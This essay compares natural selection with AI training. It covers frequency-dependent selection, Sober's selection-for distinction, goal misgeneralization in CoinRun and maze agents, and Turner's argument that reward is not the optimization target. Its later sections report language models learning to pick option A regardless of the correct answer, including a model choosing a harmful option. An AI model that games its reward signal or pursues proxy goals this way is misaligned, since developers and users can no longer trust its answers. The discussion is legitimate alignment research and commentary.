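
A tree does better than a bush in either setting, so selection favours trees throughout. Yet the average falls from 10 seedlings to 6. Biologists call this *frequency-dependent* selection, because the fitness of a type depends on how common each type is. *Evolutionarily stable strategy analysis and its links to demography and genetics* notes that selection can also fail to raise the average because recombination, the reshuffling of genes in sexual reproduction, can break up good combinations.

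Frequency dependence can also make selection cycle. Sotala's other textbook example is a bacterium that makes both a toxin and its antidote, so it kills its competitors and spreads. Once every survivor is immune, making the toxin wastes energy, and bacteria that make only the antidote take over. Once no bacteria make the toxin, making the antidote wastes energy too, and selection removes it. The population is then defenceless, and a toxin-maker can spread again.

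A commenter on the post objected that game theory handles such cases easily. One player's gain is often another's loss, and everyone can end up worse off even though each player maximizes its own payoff. That is correct, so the trees refute only the idea that selection always increases a population's fitness. They are still consistent with the idea that each organism looks as if it were maximizing its own fitness, because each tree leaves more seedlings than a bush would in its place.

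### Grafen's maximizing agents

The biologist Alan Grafen has tried to give that second idea a rigorous mathematical basis in what he calls the formal Darwinism project. He describes the organism as an agent with a set of available strategies and a quantity to maximize, and separately describes how gene frequencies change. He then links the two descriptions by proving that every individual is using the best available strategy if and only if selection is changing no gene frequencies and no available alternative would spread if it appeared.

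*The purpose of adaptation* uses Fisher's theorem to defend a similar position. It argues only that selection leads organisms to look as if their purpose were to maximize fitness, whether or not they fully succeed.

Grafen's links match states of a population to states of an imaginary agent, but they don't prove that a population will reach the state in which everyone does best. *Defining fitness in an uncertain world*, a later paper in the same project, shows that the explicit results about maximization also need extra assumptions about genetics. Okasha objects that the results leave out frequency-dependent selection and don't deal properly with genetic constraints. For example, suppose the fittest moths carry one copy of each of two variants of a gene. When two of them mate, on average only half their offspring have that combination, so selection can never produce a population in which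 every moth has it.

*A simple completion of Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection* (Grafen, 2020) gives a formula for the total change in mean fitness. Fisher's theorem covers only one part of that change, so the formula adds to his variance term others for the worsening environment, crowding, new mutations and stabilizing selection, which favours middling values of a trait.

According to Wilson, Okasha concludes that theory does not justify the general claim that selection maximizes fitness, and that "adaptationism in biology must ultimately be justified on empirical rather than theoretical grounds". In *Wright’s Adaptive Landscape, Fisher’s Fundamental Theorem*, Okasha examines the popular image of a population climbing a hill whose height is mean fitness, and argues that populations climb only under particular conditions and even then don't usually take the steepest route.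 Birch suggests looking for maximization principles that hold under stated conditions, then showing that a particular trait evolved under those conditions.

A weaker version of the AI argument can withstand this objection. It requires only that selection favoured human appetites, sexual desire and parental feeling because people who had them tended to leave more descendants, which few biologists would dispute. But theory does not support describing selection as a process that lowers one fixed loss over the whole of human history.

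### Did the breeder optimize for fitness?

Sotala has another objection, which would apply even if mean fitness always rose. He argues that selection is for the trait itself, and that fitness measures how strongly selection favours that trait. His example is a breeder who likes pale moths.

Colour in these moths depends on one gene with a light variant, B1, and a dark variant, B2. The breeder starts with 100 moths. Every moth with two light copies looks pale enough to breed, as do 75% of those with one copy of each and 50% of those with two dark copies. Each breeding moth passes on 100 copies of the gene.

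| Genotype | Moths | Allowed to breed | B1 copies passed on | B2 copies passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1B1 (light) | 36 | 36 | 3,600 | 0 |
| B1B2 (between) | 48 | 36 | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| B2B2 (dark) | 16 | 8 | 0 | 800 |
| **Total** | **100** | **80** | **5,400** | **2,600** |

The original moths carry 120 copies of B1, the light variant (two in each of the 36 light moths and one in each of the 48 intermediate moths), and 80 copies of B2, the dark variant. The light variant starts at a frequency of 120/200, or 0.6. In the next generation it has 5,400 of the 8,000 copies, a frequency of 0.675. Its fitness, the number of copies passed on per original copy, is 5,400/120 = 45. The dark variant's fitness is 2,600/80 = 32.5.

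Mean fitness also rises. If the moths mate at random and the breeder applies the same rule again, 83.75% of the next generation will breed instead of 80%. This fits the simple reading of Fisher's theorem, but the breeder was optimizing for lightness. The fitnesses of 45 and 32.5 only measure how strongly he favoured it. Whatever anyone selects for has the highest fitness by definition, so if he had preferred dark moths, the same calculation would have given the dark variant the higher number.

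Sotala then replaces the breeder with birds. Most peppered moths in England were pale until soot darkened the cities, where dark moths became more common because birds had more trouble seeing them. When the air cleared, pale moths became common again. The equations are the same as in the breeder's case, so Sotala concludes that nature was selecting for pale moths, then dark ones, then pale ones again. On this view, neither nature nor the breeder was selecting for fitness.

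One commenter agreed about the breeder but not about the birds. The breeder's taste determines which moths reproduce, whereas in the wild the state of the trees determines which colour helps a moth survive. If someone blackened the bark, the breeder's moths would keep getting paler while wild moths got darker. The commenter therefore thinks that survival and reproduction describe what nature selects for better than either colour does.

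I think this dispute is about more than words because the answer affects what we should expect of AI. Sotala compares training an AI to care about human values with selecting people to care about their children, which largely worked. If we instead compare the AI's training objective with fitness, the human record looks much worse.

Sotala also stresses that the criterion keeps changing in nature but not when a person trains a picture classifier. Another commenter replied that training has no single target either, since each step of gradient descent follows whatever lowers the loss on the current batch of examples. But those batches usually come from one dataset, and the loss function stays the same. Evolution looks more like reinforcement learning against improving opponents, as with AlphaZero. Sotala answers that even there the rules still define winning in the same way, whereas the toxin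 went from helping the bacteria to hurting them.

### Squirrels, beavers and adaptation-executers

The claim that humans don't pursue fitness has firmer support. The evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides described organisms as *adaptation-executers*, not *fitness-maximizers*, a phrase Yudkowsky later used as the title of an essay. A fitness-maximizer would work out which action leads to the most descendants and take it. An adaptation-executer acts on the drives and responses that helped its ancestors reproduce, even after they stop helping.

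*Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, another page of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of squirrels, which hoard nuts because they have an urge to, possibly without knowing that it means food in winter. A squirrel that hoarded as part of a plan to survive and mate would probably choose places it could remember. In the few studies the supplement mentions, squirrels left upwards of 70% of their nuts unrecovered, mostly because they seemed to forget where they had put them. Beavers plug holes when they hear running water, but they ignored visible leaks that researchers had built to be silent.

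Yudkowsky and Soares explain this by the order of events. Squirrels had to survive winters long before any squirrel could have understood winter, and it was easier for evolution to produce an urge to hoard than a brain that could plan. Similarly, genes that connected sweetness to pleasure were easier to come by than genes for a concept of nutrition. In a footnote they concede that natural selection is not particularly simple or unified, and that what people know about nutrition does sometimes change what they eat. The first concession is in tension with the "single, unified objective" of the main text, but their explanation of why evolution produced simple proxies doesn't depend on selection having a single objective.

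Yudkowsky points out in *Thou Art Godshatter* that nobody had an explicit concept of inclusive fitness before the 20th century. Many people have the concept now, but it hasn't replaced their other motives. In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Soares imagines someone offering to replace your elaborate visual sense because it is an inefficient way to optimize for fitness. Most of us would refuse to give up the pleasure of looking at things, even if we believed the replacement would give us more grandchildren.

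### Was contraception a break?

Contraception is the standard evidence that people have departed from what selection favoured. On the usual account, selection gave people a desire for sex, which led to children until contraception let people have sex without having them. Sotala thinks this account gets the history wrong. He argues that a desire for sex was never enough, because a baby dies if nobody looks after it for years. Selection must also have favoured wanting children and wanting to care for them, and most people still want both. He cites a 2022 study in which 22% of people neither had children nor wanted any, so the other 78% either had children or wanted them.

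People could also limit their families long before modern contraception, by infanticide or neglect. Sotala quotes *The Anthropology of Childhood* on the Ache, foragers in Paraguay who killed about a fifth of their children, and on the Ayoreo of Bolivia, among whom 54 of the 141 births in one study ended in infanticide. Foragers have small families because they have to carry small children and feed them for years, while farmers have large ones because they can put children to work. Sotala therefore thinks that selection gave people several desires and a way of weighing them that responds to circumstances. He adds a suggestion by the economist Robin Hanson that wealth is returning us to the habits of foragers. If so, the same weighing of desires would explain why modern families are small.

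The essayist Gwern replied that infanticide is a terrible substitute for contraception because the mother has already been through a pregnancy, which takes a great deal of energy and may kill her. Another commenter thought this danger was overstated because a German midwife had recorded only one maternal death in 350 births, though that risk would still add up over a lifetime of pregnancies. A third commenter raised a problem with Hanson's suggestion, which is that many rich countries now have too few births to replace their populations, while forager societies had enough.

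Gwern's main challenge, though, was that almost any man reading the discussion could multiply his fitness a hundredfold by donating to sperm banks, for less effort than he puts into video games. Some donors have hundreds of children, and nothing sets them apart except an unusual wish to have many. Another commenter said that sending a donation arranged over the internet costs about $125, mostly for overnight shipping, with about a 10% chance of pregnancy per cycle. That comes to roughly $1,250 a pregnancy, and the recipient often pays the shipping.

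Sotala answered that our ancestors had no sperm banks, so selection never favoured using them, and nothing more needs explaining. That may well be the right explanation, but it supports Gwern's point. A man whose goal was to spread his genes would become a donor once he learned that he could, even if his ancestors never had the option. A represented goal and a set of inherited drives lead to different behaviour in new circumstances, and nearly all men behave as the drives would predict.

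Other defenders of the argument accept most of what Sotala says about drives. One commenter had never thought that people acquired new desires. He thinks that the old desires persist but now have different consequences, and that the argument never needed more than this. He added that the more abstract a drive is, the more its results can change. For example, people have always feared death and disease, but only recently could that fear lead them to eradicate smallpox. Sotala replied that someone from the distant past would easily understand the eradication of smallpox and might cheer. He thinks we would generally be happy with the result if an AI's goals carried over to new circumstances in that way.

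But his imagined visitor from the past is also human, and we recognize our ancestors' values because we inherited the drives behind them. In the AI argument, the developers correspond to natural selection, not to the ancestors. A model could keep the same goals from training to deployment, and earlier versions of it could endorse those goals, even if the developers had intended different ones.

### How far have people strayed?

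Gwern gauges how much difference it makes that people don't pursue fitness by comparing what a man does with what he could do. By that measure, nearly everyone forgoes almost all the fitness available to them.

*Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* uses a different measure, population size, and reaches the opposite conclusion. Human intelligence enormously increased the human population, so by evolution's standard it was a great success. If intelligence commonly led species to act against their own fitness, we should find traces of species that became intelligent and then died out, such as ruined cities built by the ancestors of elephants. A commenter making a similar argument on Sotala's post adds that evolution works on whole populations, in which most individuals always do badly, so it matters little that a typical man doesn't donate to a sperm bank.

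The missing ruins are weak evidence, because as far as we know technological intelligence has evolved only once. Population growth is a real success, but it shows that people's goals have served fitness so far, not that fitness was one of them. One critic expects those goals to stop serving fitness when people have more options that they like but that do nothing for their genes, such as uploading their minds to computers. The reply was that this is a prediction, so an argument from history can't use it as evidence. I think that reply is right, and it leaves both sides with only a short and unfinished history to argue from.

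Katja Grace goes further in *Have we really forsaken natural selection?* (2023), arguing that selection in the broadest sense favours whatever continues to exist, and that humanity may last a very long time and spread across galaxies. On that view, people look "weirdly aligned" with natural selection. A commenter objected that this amounts to group selection. Selection favours individuals who outcompete their neighbours, even when they are driving the group to extinction. Trees that shade one another are a mild example.

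I think another reply to Grace is more important. In animal evolution so far, selection has only favored genes made of DNA. Suppose our descendants replace their DNA with something else and flourish. We could say that animal evolution was optimizing DNA and our descendants failed, or that it was optimizing any heritable material and they succeeded. Both descriptions fit the history of animal evolution up to now, and nothing in that history makes one of them correct.

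This leaves the size of the gap between humans and evolution undefined. *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* says that one could in principle compare two optimizers by how much their objectives agree across possible states of the world. But a brain's objective is a complicated stand-in for fitness that varies from person to person, and nobody can write it down. Evolution, unlike training, also has no written objective to compare it with.

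### What one case can support

Even if fitness shouldn't be called an objective, humans are still proof that selection can produce minds that want something other than what it selected for. Selection favoured certain drives because they led to more descendants, and it produced people who understand this and mostly want other things.

*AGI Ruin* relies on the human case for much more. Yudkowsky anticipates the objection that gradient descent is different from natural selection and replies that humans are our only example of an outer process that produced general intelligence, so ignoring them is reckless. But one example is little evidence of how often something happens, and we can't use it to work out why it happened when several possible causes were present at once. Human goals may have diverged from fitness because the traits that selection favoured kept changing, because pleasures were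 easier to build than concepts, or because a genome can't hold a concept like fitness. The human case fits either of the first two explanations, and a fixed loss should produce a much smaller gap if the main cause was the changing target, but might help very little if it was the ease of building pleasures.

The same problem limits Sotala's optimism, which he offers only as weak evidence. He suggests that an AI trained on one constant criterion should keep to it better than people have kept to theirs. A constant criterion does remove one source of trouble, but his best example is the moth breeder, who selected for colour. The breeder could see directly whether a moth had the colour he wanted. An engineer who wants an honest model can only check its answers, and a model might give honest answers for more than one reason.

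## If two things were always rewarded together, which one was the model trained for?

An engineer who rewards honest answers also rewards answers that look honest to whoever checks them. If every answer in training has both properties or neither, then "we trained it to be honest" is ambiguous, even setting aside what the model wants. Philosophers have argued about the same ambiguity in natural selection for decades.

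### The toy with the green balls

In *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism* (2008), the philosopher Elliott Sober distinguishes *selection of* a trait from *selection for* it. There is selection of a trait if individuals with it are fitter on average than individuals without it, and selection for a trait if having it causes organisms to survive and reproduce better.

His example is a toy that belonged to his young son. A closed cylinder holds a stack of discs with holes in them, large in the top disc and smaller further down. When someone shakes the cylinder, each ball falls until the holes are too small for it, so the smallest balls end up at the bottom. Balls of the same size also have the same colour, and the smallest are green (black in the version reprinted in the blog post *Is Hodges' model a selection machine?* (2017)). There was therefore selection of the small balls and of the green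 ones, since they are the same balls. But the selection was for smallness, because their size let them through. A small pink ball would also have reached the bottom, and a large green one would have stayed near the top. Likewise, there was selection of the heart's thumping only because it came with the pumping, which was selected for.

### White bears and black nuisances

Jerry Fodor, another philosopher, doubted that natural selection could support this distinction. In his 2007 essay *Why Pigs Don't Have Wings*, he asks whether selection favoured polar bears for being white or for matching their surroundings. On snow, the two traits go together. A breeder could tell us which trait she had in mind, but natural selection has no intentions. *Fodor Against Darwinism* makes the same point about frogs. If the only small black things flying about are flies, a frog that catches flies also catches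 "ambient black nuisances".

Fodor later wrote a book on this with Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini. Sober (2010), in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, sets out their argument in steps:

1. If selection was for one of two traits that always occur together, then certain claims about what would have happened must be true, such as that this trait would have spread without the other.
2. Only an intelligent selector or general laws about selection could make such claims true.
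3. Natural selection is mindless.
4. There are no such laws, because whether a trait helps depends on too many other things.
5. So selection is never for one of the two traits and not the other.

Sober accepts that selection is mindless but thinks biology has plenty of suitable laws, which biologists call models. One of R. A. Fisher's models implies that if males outnumber females in a randomly mating population, and sons and daughters take the same resources to raise, there will be selection for producing daughters. This holds for any such population, including imaginary ones.

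The standard reply to Fodor is that "selection for" is a claim about causes, and we can separate causes by changing one thing at a time. Someone who gets tipsy on whiskey with ice can try the whiskey alone and then the ice water. When two genes always occur together, geneticists similarly disable one, then the other, then both. Ventura discusses fruit flies whose dark bodies go with a faulty rhythm of movement. If dark flies with a normal rhythm would still do well against a dark background, and pale flies with the faulty rhythm would not, then selection was for the colour.

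In a reply to critics written for the paperback edition of *What Darwin Got Wrong* (2010), Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini agree that there is a fact about which trait causes fitness, and that scientists can discover it. They deny only that the theory of natural selection can identify it. Biologists could accept this much smaller claim and carry on with their experiments. Fodor had also conceded that the toy's mechanism determines what the toy selects for, and Sober asks why mechanisms in nature can't do the same.

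This reply leaves open what triggers a response, even when we know why selection favoured it. A frog that caught only black pellets would starve, so selection favoured snapping because it brought in food. But the frog's visual system may respond to any small dark thing that moves. Some philosophers have used Sober's distinction to argue that the frog's brain represents flies rather than dark specks. *On Several Misuses of Sober's Selection for/Selection of Distinction* (Artiga, 2011) describes the serious criticism this argument received.

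### Two engineers and a maze

In the training mazes that Hubinger and colleagues imagine, where every door is red, two reward functions fit equally well:

O_base = 1 if the agent reached a door, 0 otherwise

O_alt = 1 if the agent reached something red, 0 otherwise

Suppose that nothing else in the training mazes is red. Every route that ends at a door then ends at something red, and the reverse, so the two functions give the same reward for anything the agent could do there. In the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, the update after each attempt is

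θ(new) = θ(old) + η × R × ∇ log π_θ(attempt)

Here R is the reward, η is the step size, and the last term is the direction of change in the parameters θ that makes that attempt more probable. R is the same under both functions, so the new parameters are the same too, and this holds for every later attempt.

If two engineers start with the same network and the same random numbers, and one trains with O_base while the other trains with O_alt, they will end up with identical networks. No test of the networks could reveal which function each engineer used.

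By Sober's definition, the two engineers still selected for different things. The first engineer's program would have rewarded a blue door but not a red bucket, and the second engineer's program would have done the opposite. We could learn this by reading the code or by asking the engineers, as Fodor would ask a breeder. But neither program ever scored a blue door or a red bucket, so this difference between the programs never affected an update to the network.

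Even when the engineer who wrote O_base says it, "we trained it to find doors" is ambiguous. Reaching doors did earn the reward, but training may not have strengthened a tendency to head for doors as such. If the network steers by colour, it reaches doors because they are red, and training strengthened its tendency to head for red things. Like the frog, the network would then have a response that was favoured for one effect, reaching doors, but is triggered by something else, the colour red.

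In a new maze with a blue door and some red objects, the network might go to the door, go to a red object, or wander without reaching either. The reward in training was compatible with all three behaviors, so it doesn't determine which one occurs. That depends on the network's initial parameters and its *inductive bias*, the tendency of a network and its training method to settle on some solutions rather than others that fit the training equally well.

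*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves in general that training in an environment that is ambiguous between goals may produce an agent that pursues the wrong goal elsewhere. It applies the result to honesty. A model may learn to simulate whatever evaluates its answers instead of learning to be honest, even if every evaluation in training was correct.

### The coin at the end of the level

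The best-known experiment on this problem used small networks that played video games. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a game in which a character starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. The researchers then put it in random places.

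The agent still got past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues use the term *goal misgeneralization* for cases like this, where an agent remains competent in a new environment but appears to pursue something other than the training reward. The pseudo-alignment described by Hubinger and colleagues is the same kind of mismatch in a mesa-optimizer. The agent's goal counts as misgeneralized relative to what the researchers intended, because running right earned the same reward in training as seeking the coin.

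An agent that runs right will hit many coins by accident, so its success rate needs to be compared with a baseline. In a later rerun, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The trained agent may have done better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin in a random place in a small share of levels. When just 2% of levels were like this, agents were much more likely to go for the coin in the test, and a larger share helped further. Running past the coin earned nothing in those levels, so the updates could favour one goal over the other. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah and colleagues found that spreading coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough to train an agent that found them anywhere.

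The 2% figure isn't special, though. In a maze game where the reward was a piece of cheese in the top right corner, Langosco and colleagues let the cheese appear in a wider and wider area around the corner. The agent kept using the location as a guide until the area was quite large.

Another of their mazes resembles the one with red doors. They trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. A preference for lines and a preference for yellow would have earned the same reward in training, so the result reflects the network's bias towards colour.

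Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn substitutes that use simpler features or give more frequent feedback than the real goal. In one game, agents needed keys to open chests, and only opening chests earned a reward. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys, though it could use only half of them.

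Ruling out the coin still leaves more than one candidate. The CoinRun agent might have been heading for the wall, so the researchers made the wall permeable. The agent ran through it and kept going in all 114 cases. Yet the *critic*, a part of the system that estimates future reward to guide training, gave its highest estimates just before the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no clear difference to them. Training on one reward had therefore produced two different substitutes for the coin within the same system.

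These tests all concern as-if goals. Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization by asking whether a path looks more like the work of an agent with some goal or of a device that follows a fixed rule. In a small grid world, they calculated a 99.99% probability that a path to the goal's old location came from an agent, and about a 7% probability for a path that got stuck after they moved the starting point. The calculation uses only the path, and they say their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimization.

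Later work tries to choose training levels that separate the candidates. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) favours levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. An agent that only runs right does badly when the coin is behind it, so this method would give it more of those levels. But the method can only choose from levels that someone has made possible. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead tries to predict an agent's behaviour from the stages of its training, using more than 100 training sequences and testing each agent in over 250 new environments.

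### Language models that choose A

Language models can make the same kind of mistake. Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, turned school maths problems into multiple-choice questions and used reinforcement learning to train small open models on them. In one version of the training, the correct answer was always option A. The rewarded answer was therefore always correct, but a model could reach it either by solving the problem or by always choosing A.

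They then tested the models on 135 new problems with the answers shuffled. After ordinary training, Llama 3.1 8B got 82% right and chose A 26% of the time. After training with the answer always at A, it got 31% right and chose A 94% of the time. Some larger Qwen2.5 models kept solving the problems after the same training. Since the rewards followed the same rule for every model, the difference has to come from the models and how they learn.

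Some models worked out the correct number and then chose A anyway, so the training had not simply destroyed their ability to do the maths. For Qwen2.5 3B, a language model judge found this in about 66% of answers, while a stricter check of the final number in the reasoning found it in 19%. Both rates had risen sharply from near zero.

The habit could also spread to unrelated questions. Mishra and colleagues gave the models a choice between a harmful option and honest work. Qwen2.5 1.5B chose the harmful option in 84% of samples when it was option A and never when it was option B. If they had tested only the first arrangement, the model would have seemed to prefer harm. This was a single question, sampled 50 times, but swapping the options was enough to distinguish a preference for harm from a preference for option A. Further training with shuffled answers removed the habit in some models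 but left much of it in others.

Such coincidences can arise by accident. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) traced odd behaviour in the open model Tülu 3 to its published training data. The word "elucidate" appeared about 2,000 times, 85% of them in one coding dataset, and the model had learned to answer formally worded requests with unrequested code. It had also seen about 250 questions like "When did James Watt invent the airplane?", where the right response was that he didn't. It then denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Adding questions with true premises reduced the problem, much as moving a few coins did in CoinRun. The researchers found similar failures in commercial models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, which called 5 + 8 = 13 incorrect and then gave 13 as the right answer.

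The general reason, according to *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026), is that the updates don't separate the part of the training signal that makes a task learnable from whatever merely accompanies it. The paper proposes a way to find the accompanying part and block the model from relying on it.

An experiment on cheese preferences gives the clearest evidence that a model's starting point matters. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B on different documents. One set attributed a list of cheese preferences to a concern for affordability, and the other attributed the same preferences to pro-American values. Both copies were then trained on the same conversations expressing those preferences, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie. Afterwards, the affordability copy preferred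 cheaper things in areas like art and transport, while the other copy took more pro-American positions on political questions. Copies trained only on the documents showed these values less strongly.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) suggests that such effects can fade. OpenAI trained one copy of a model similar to o4-mini on about 230,000 documents in which AI systems behave well, and another on as many in which they behave badly. Both copies then went through reasoning training, mostly on maths and code. They still differed on questions close to the documents, but as agents on realistic tasks, they behaved about as well as each other and as a copy trained on neither set. However, the reasoning training included no examples of good conduct that the documents could explain. OpenAI tested whether the effects of earlier training survive a lot of training on other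 things, whereas Li and colleagues tested whether earlier training determines what a model learns from ambiguous examples.

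## Where does writing about AI mistake the training objective for the model's goal?

When several goals would earn the same reward in training, we can't determine from the reward alone which one a model learned. Much writing about AI overlooks this and treats the training objective as the model's goal. Examples are the claims that a language model only wants to predict the next word and that reinforcement learning by definition produces systems that want reward. The training objective does help explain how the model came to have its parameters, which is an ultimate explanation. But both claims treat it as a proximate explanation, a description of what happens inside the model when it answers a question.

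### Only predicting the next word

Few careful writers say that a language model *wants* to predict the next word, but more say that it does nothing else. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), by the philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann, quotes two well-known versions of this claim. The computer scientist Murray Shanahan wrote that a bare-bones language model doesn't really know anything because "all it does, at a fundamental level, is sequence prediction". The linguist Emily Bender and colleagues called such a model a stochastic parrot, a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" without any reference to meaning.

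Both sensibly warned people not to take fluent text as proof of a mind. Shanahan's premise is also true of the output, since the model takes in text and returns probabilities for the next word. But it doesn't follow that the model's internal mechanisms "cannot in themselves be sensitive to the truth" of what it predicts, as he concluded. If a text reads "The capital of the country just north of Burundi is", a model that somehow keeps track of countries' locations and capitals will give a high probability to "Kigali". Getting facts right often helps to predict text, so training may well favour mechanisms that do it.

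Levinstein and Herrmann compare a language model to an investor who cares only about profit, yet needs beliefs about companies to make money. But they also cite evolutionary models in which selection favours fixed responses over learning, or even favours misperception. They conclude that whether language models have beliefs is largely an empirical question.

In one experiment, researchers trained *probes*, small programs that read a network's internal activity, on the language model LLaMA 30B. The training data paired simple statements with their negations. A probe scored well if its answers were confident and consistent, meaning that the probabilities it gave a statement and its negation added up to about 1. The researchers hoped that only a probe that had found the model's own sense of true and false could do this. The probes did score well, but they were right only 50% to 57% of the time,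 when guessing would give 50%. Most had learned to tell which sentences contained a negation.

The comparison with the investor treats the training objective as the model's goal. The investor wants profit, so the matching claim in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* is that the model tracks the truth "in order to maximize predictive accuracy". The paper acknowledges in a footnote that this ignores inner alignment. The argument doesn't need the model to have that goal, because training can favour accurate information in a model that doesn't aim to predict well.

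There is some reason to doubt that pretraining would make a model want its predictions to come true. The text in pretraining has already been written, so the model's guess can't change the next word. Once it was writing text itself, a model with that goal would have a reason to write dull, repetitive text that is easy to predict, but pretraining never favoured making text predictable.

*Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, a 2026 essay by Scott Alexander, calls the whole argument a confusion of levels. (A *token* is a word or piece of a word.) Evolution shaped human brains for survival and reproduction, but a person doing a maths problem isn't thinking about either. Alexander admits the comparison is slightly off. He thinks evolution corresponds better to the AI company, and next-word prediction to a process by which brains learn from predicting what they will sense next.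 Neuroscientists may revise that picture of the brain, but his main point would still hold, because it requires only that what a learning process optimizes for can differ from what the resulting thoughts are about.

His best example comes from research at Anthropic on how its model Claude predicts where a line of text will break. This is literally next-token prediction, because a line break is itself a token. The model has to keep track of how many characters the line already contains. A single internal quantity would be too coarse for this, and a separate one for every possible count would be wasteful. The researchers found that the model instead represents the count as a position on a spiral-like curve in a six-dimensional space, and compares it with the length of the line by rotating one such curve against another. Saying that the model "predicts the next token" is accurate here but doesn't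 describe any of this mechanism.

This removes a bad argument that language models can't understand what they write, but it doesn't show that they do. A better sentence would be "Pretraining adjusted the model to give high probabilities to the words that came next in its training text." Anyone who adds that the model understands nothing, or that it wants to predict, has to give a separate reason.

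Even the better sentence applies only to the first stage of training. After reinforcement learning, the model's probabilities are just the chances that it will produce each word, and are no longer estimates of what a human writer would have put next.

### Reward maximizers by definition

In *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* (The Conversation, 2022), Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter write that reinforcement learning defines a reward and "lets the software figure out how to maximise the reward". They warn that a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would probably be incompatible with human survival.

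"The software" could be the training program, which does search for parameters that earn more reward. It could also be the finished system, and on that reading the system already has the goal that makes it dangerous. Cohen and Hutter wrote the sentence to introduce the subject to general readers and make their actual case in a longer paper, so it would be unfair to treat the sentence as their argument. But a reader who takes "the software" to mean the finished system has accepted an important premise without seeing any evidence for it. One could write instead that reinforcement learning scores what the software does and adjusts the software to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

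The AI researcher Alex Turner (writing as TurnTrout, 2022) objected to this mistake in *Reward is not the optimization target*. He quotes a standard textbook that describes reinforcement learning as learning what to do "so as to maximize a numerical reward signal". This is a fair description of the problem that engineers set, but Turner objects that people read it as a description of the trained model.

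One reader of the essay replied that reinforcement learning (RL) agents must optimize reward: "If they do not do that, they are not RL agents". He explained that they do so by changing their behaviour over many trials, so he evidently meant the whole learning system, including the program that makes the changes. In that sense he was roughly right. But we can't learn anything about a trained model from this definition, because we would have to find out whether the model maximizes reward before we could call it an RL agent.

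A second reader wrote that "if our model uses some variant of gradient ascent", it will end up with high reward, and so in a sense it optimizes for reward. This confuses the model with the training program, which uses gradient ascent on the model.

### A policy made of two numbers

The difference is easiest to see in a policy small enough to work out by hand. Suppose it chooses between two actions, A and B. It consists of one adjustable number for each, *a* and *b*, known as *logits*, and the probability of choosing A is

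π(A) = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

Both numbers start at 0, so each action has a probability of 0.50. The policy happens to choose A, and the grader gives it a reward of 1. The update rule from the maze with the red doors, known as the *policy-gradient* rule, changes each number by the step size times the reward times the gradient of log π(A). That gradient is 1 − π(A) = 0.5 for *a* and −π(B) = −0.5 for *b*. With a step size of 1, the new values are

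*a* = 0 + 1 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.5

*b* = 0 + 1 × 1 × (−0.5) = −0.5

The probability of A is now e^0.5 / (e^0.5 + e^−0.5), or about 0.73. If the policy chooses A again and gets the same reward, the probability rises to about 0.82.

This policy has no inputs, so it never received the reward. The training program multiplied the gradient by the reward, used the result to change two numbers, and didn't use the reward again. A language model does take in text, but in the simplest training methods the reward is still only a multiplier on the gradient.

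The update also takes no account of what the policy could have done. If B would have earned a reward of 10, the calculation above would be exactly the same, and A would still become more likely. Over many attempts this evens out. The average change to *a* is

π(A) × π(B) × (reward for A − reward for B)

With rewards of 1 and 10 and equal probabilities, this is 0.25 × (1 − 10) = −2.25, so on average the updates favour B. "Reinforcement learning maximizes reward" is true in the sense that the updates, on average, move the parameters in the direction that raises expected reward. But this describes the training process, and the finished policy is still two numbers, neither of which stands for reward.

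### What Turner concluded from this

Turner writes that "reward chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". He imagines training a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever went on inside the robot just before, such as recognizing rubbish and reaching for it. Later the robot becomes clever enough to understand what the button does. Turner asks why the robot should want to press it, since nothing in its training so far has strengthened thoughts about buttons. If the robot cares about tidying up, it has a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing it would gradually make the robot care about pressing the button.

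Turner suggests replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater" so that it sounds less like a treat. *Models Don't "Get Reward"*, a post by Sam Ringer that restates the argument, compares reinforcement learning to telling a hundred dogs to sit, breeding from those that do and killing the rest. Ringer thinks this is closer to what happens than giving a dog biscuits for sitting, which is how people often describe it. The breeding eventually produces dogs that sit on command, even though no dog was ever given a biscuit.

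Some theorems prove that certain reinforcement learning algorithms end up with the best possible policy. Turner thinks these theorems have misled people. They assume that the learner tries everything often enough to find out what it leads to. He points out that if the theorems applied to people and some drug on the other side of the world were extremely rewarding, everyone would eventually travel there and take it. Real learners don't try everything, and a robot that did would soon destroy itself. In the example above, a run of early rewards for A could make the policy so likely to choose A that it hardly ever finds out what reward B gives.

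He also answers people who say that since training selects for high reward, it must produce agents that want it. Evolution is a counterexample, because it selected for inclusive fitness without producing animals that want it.

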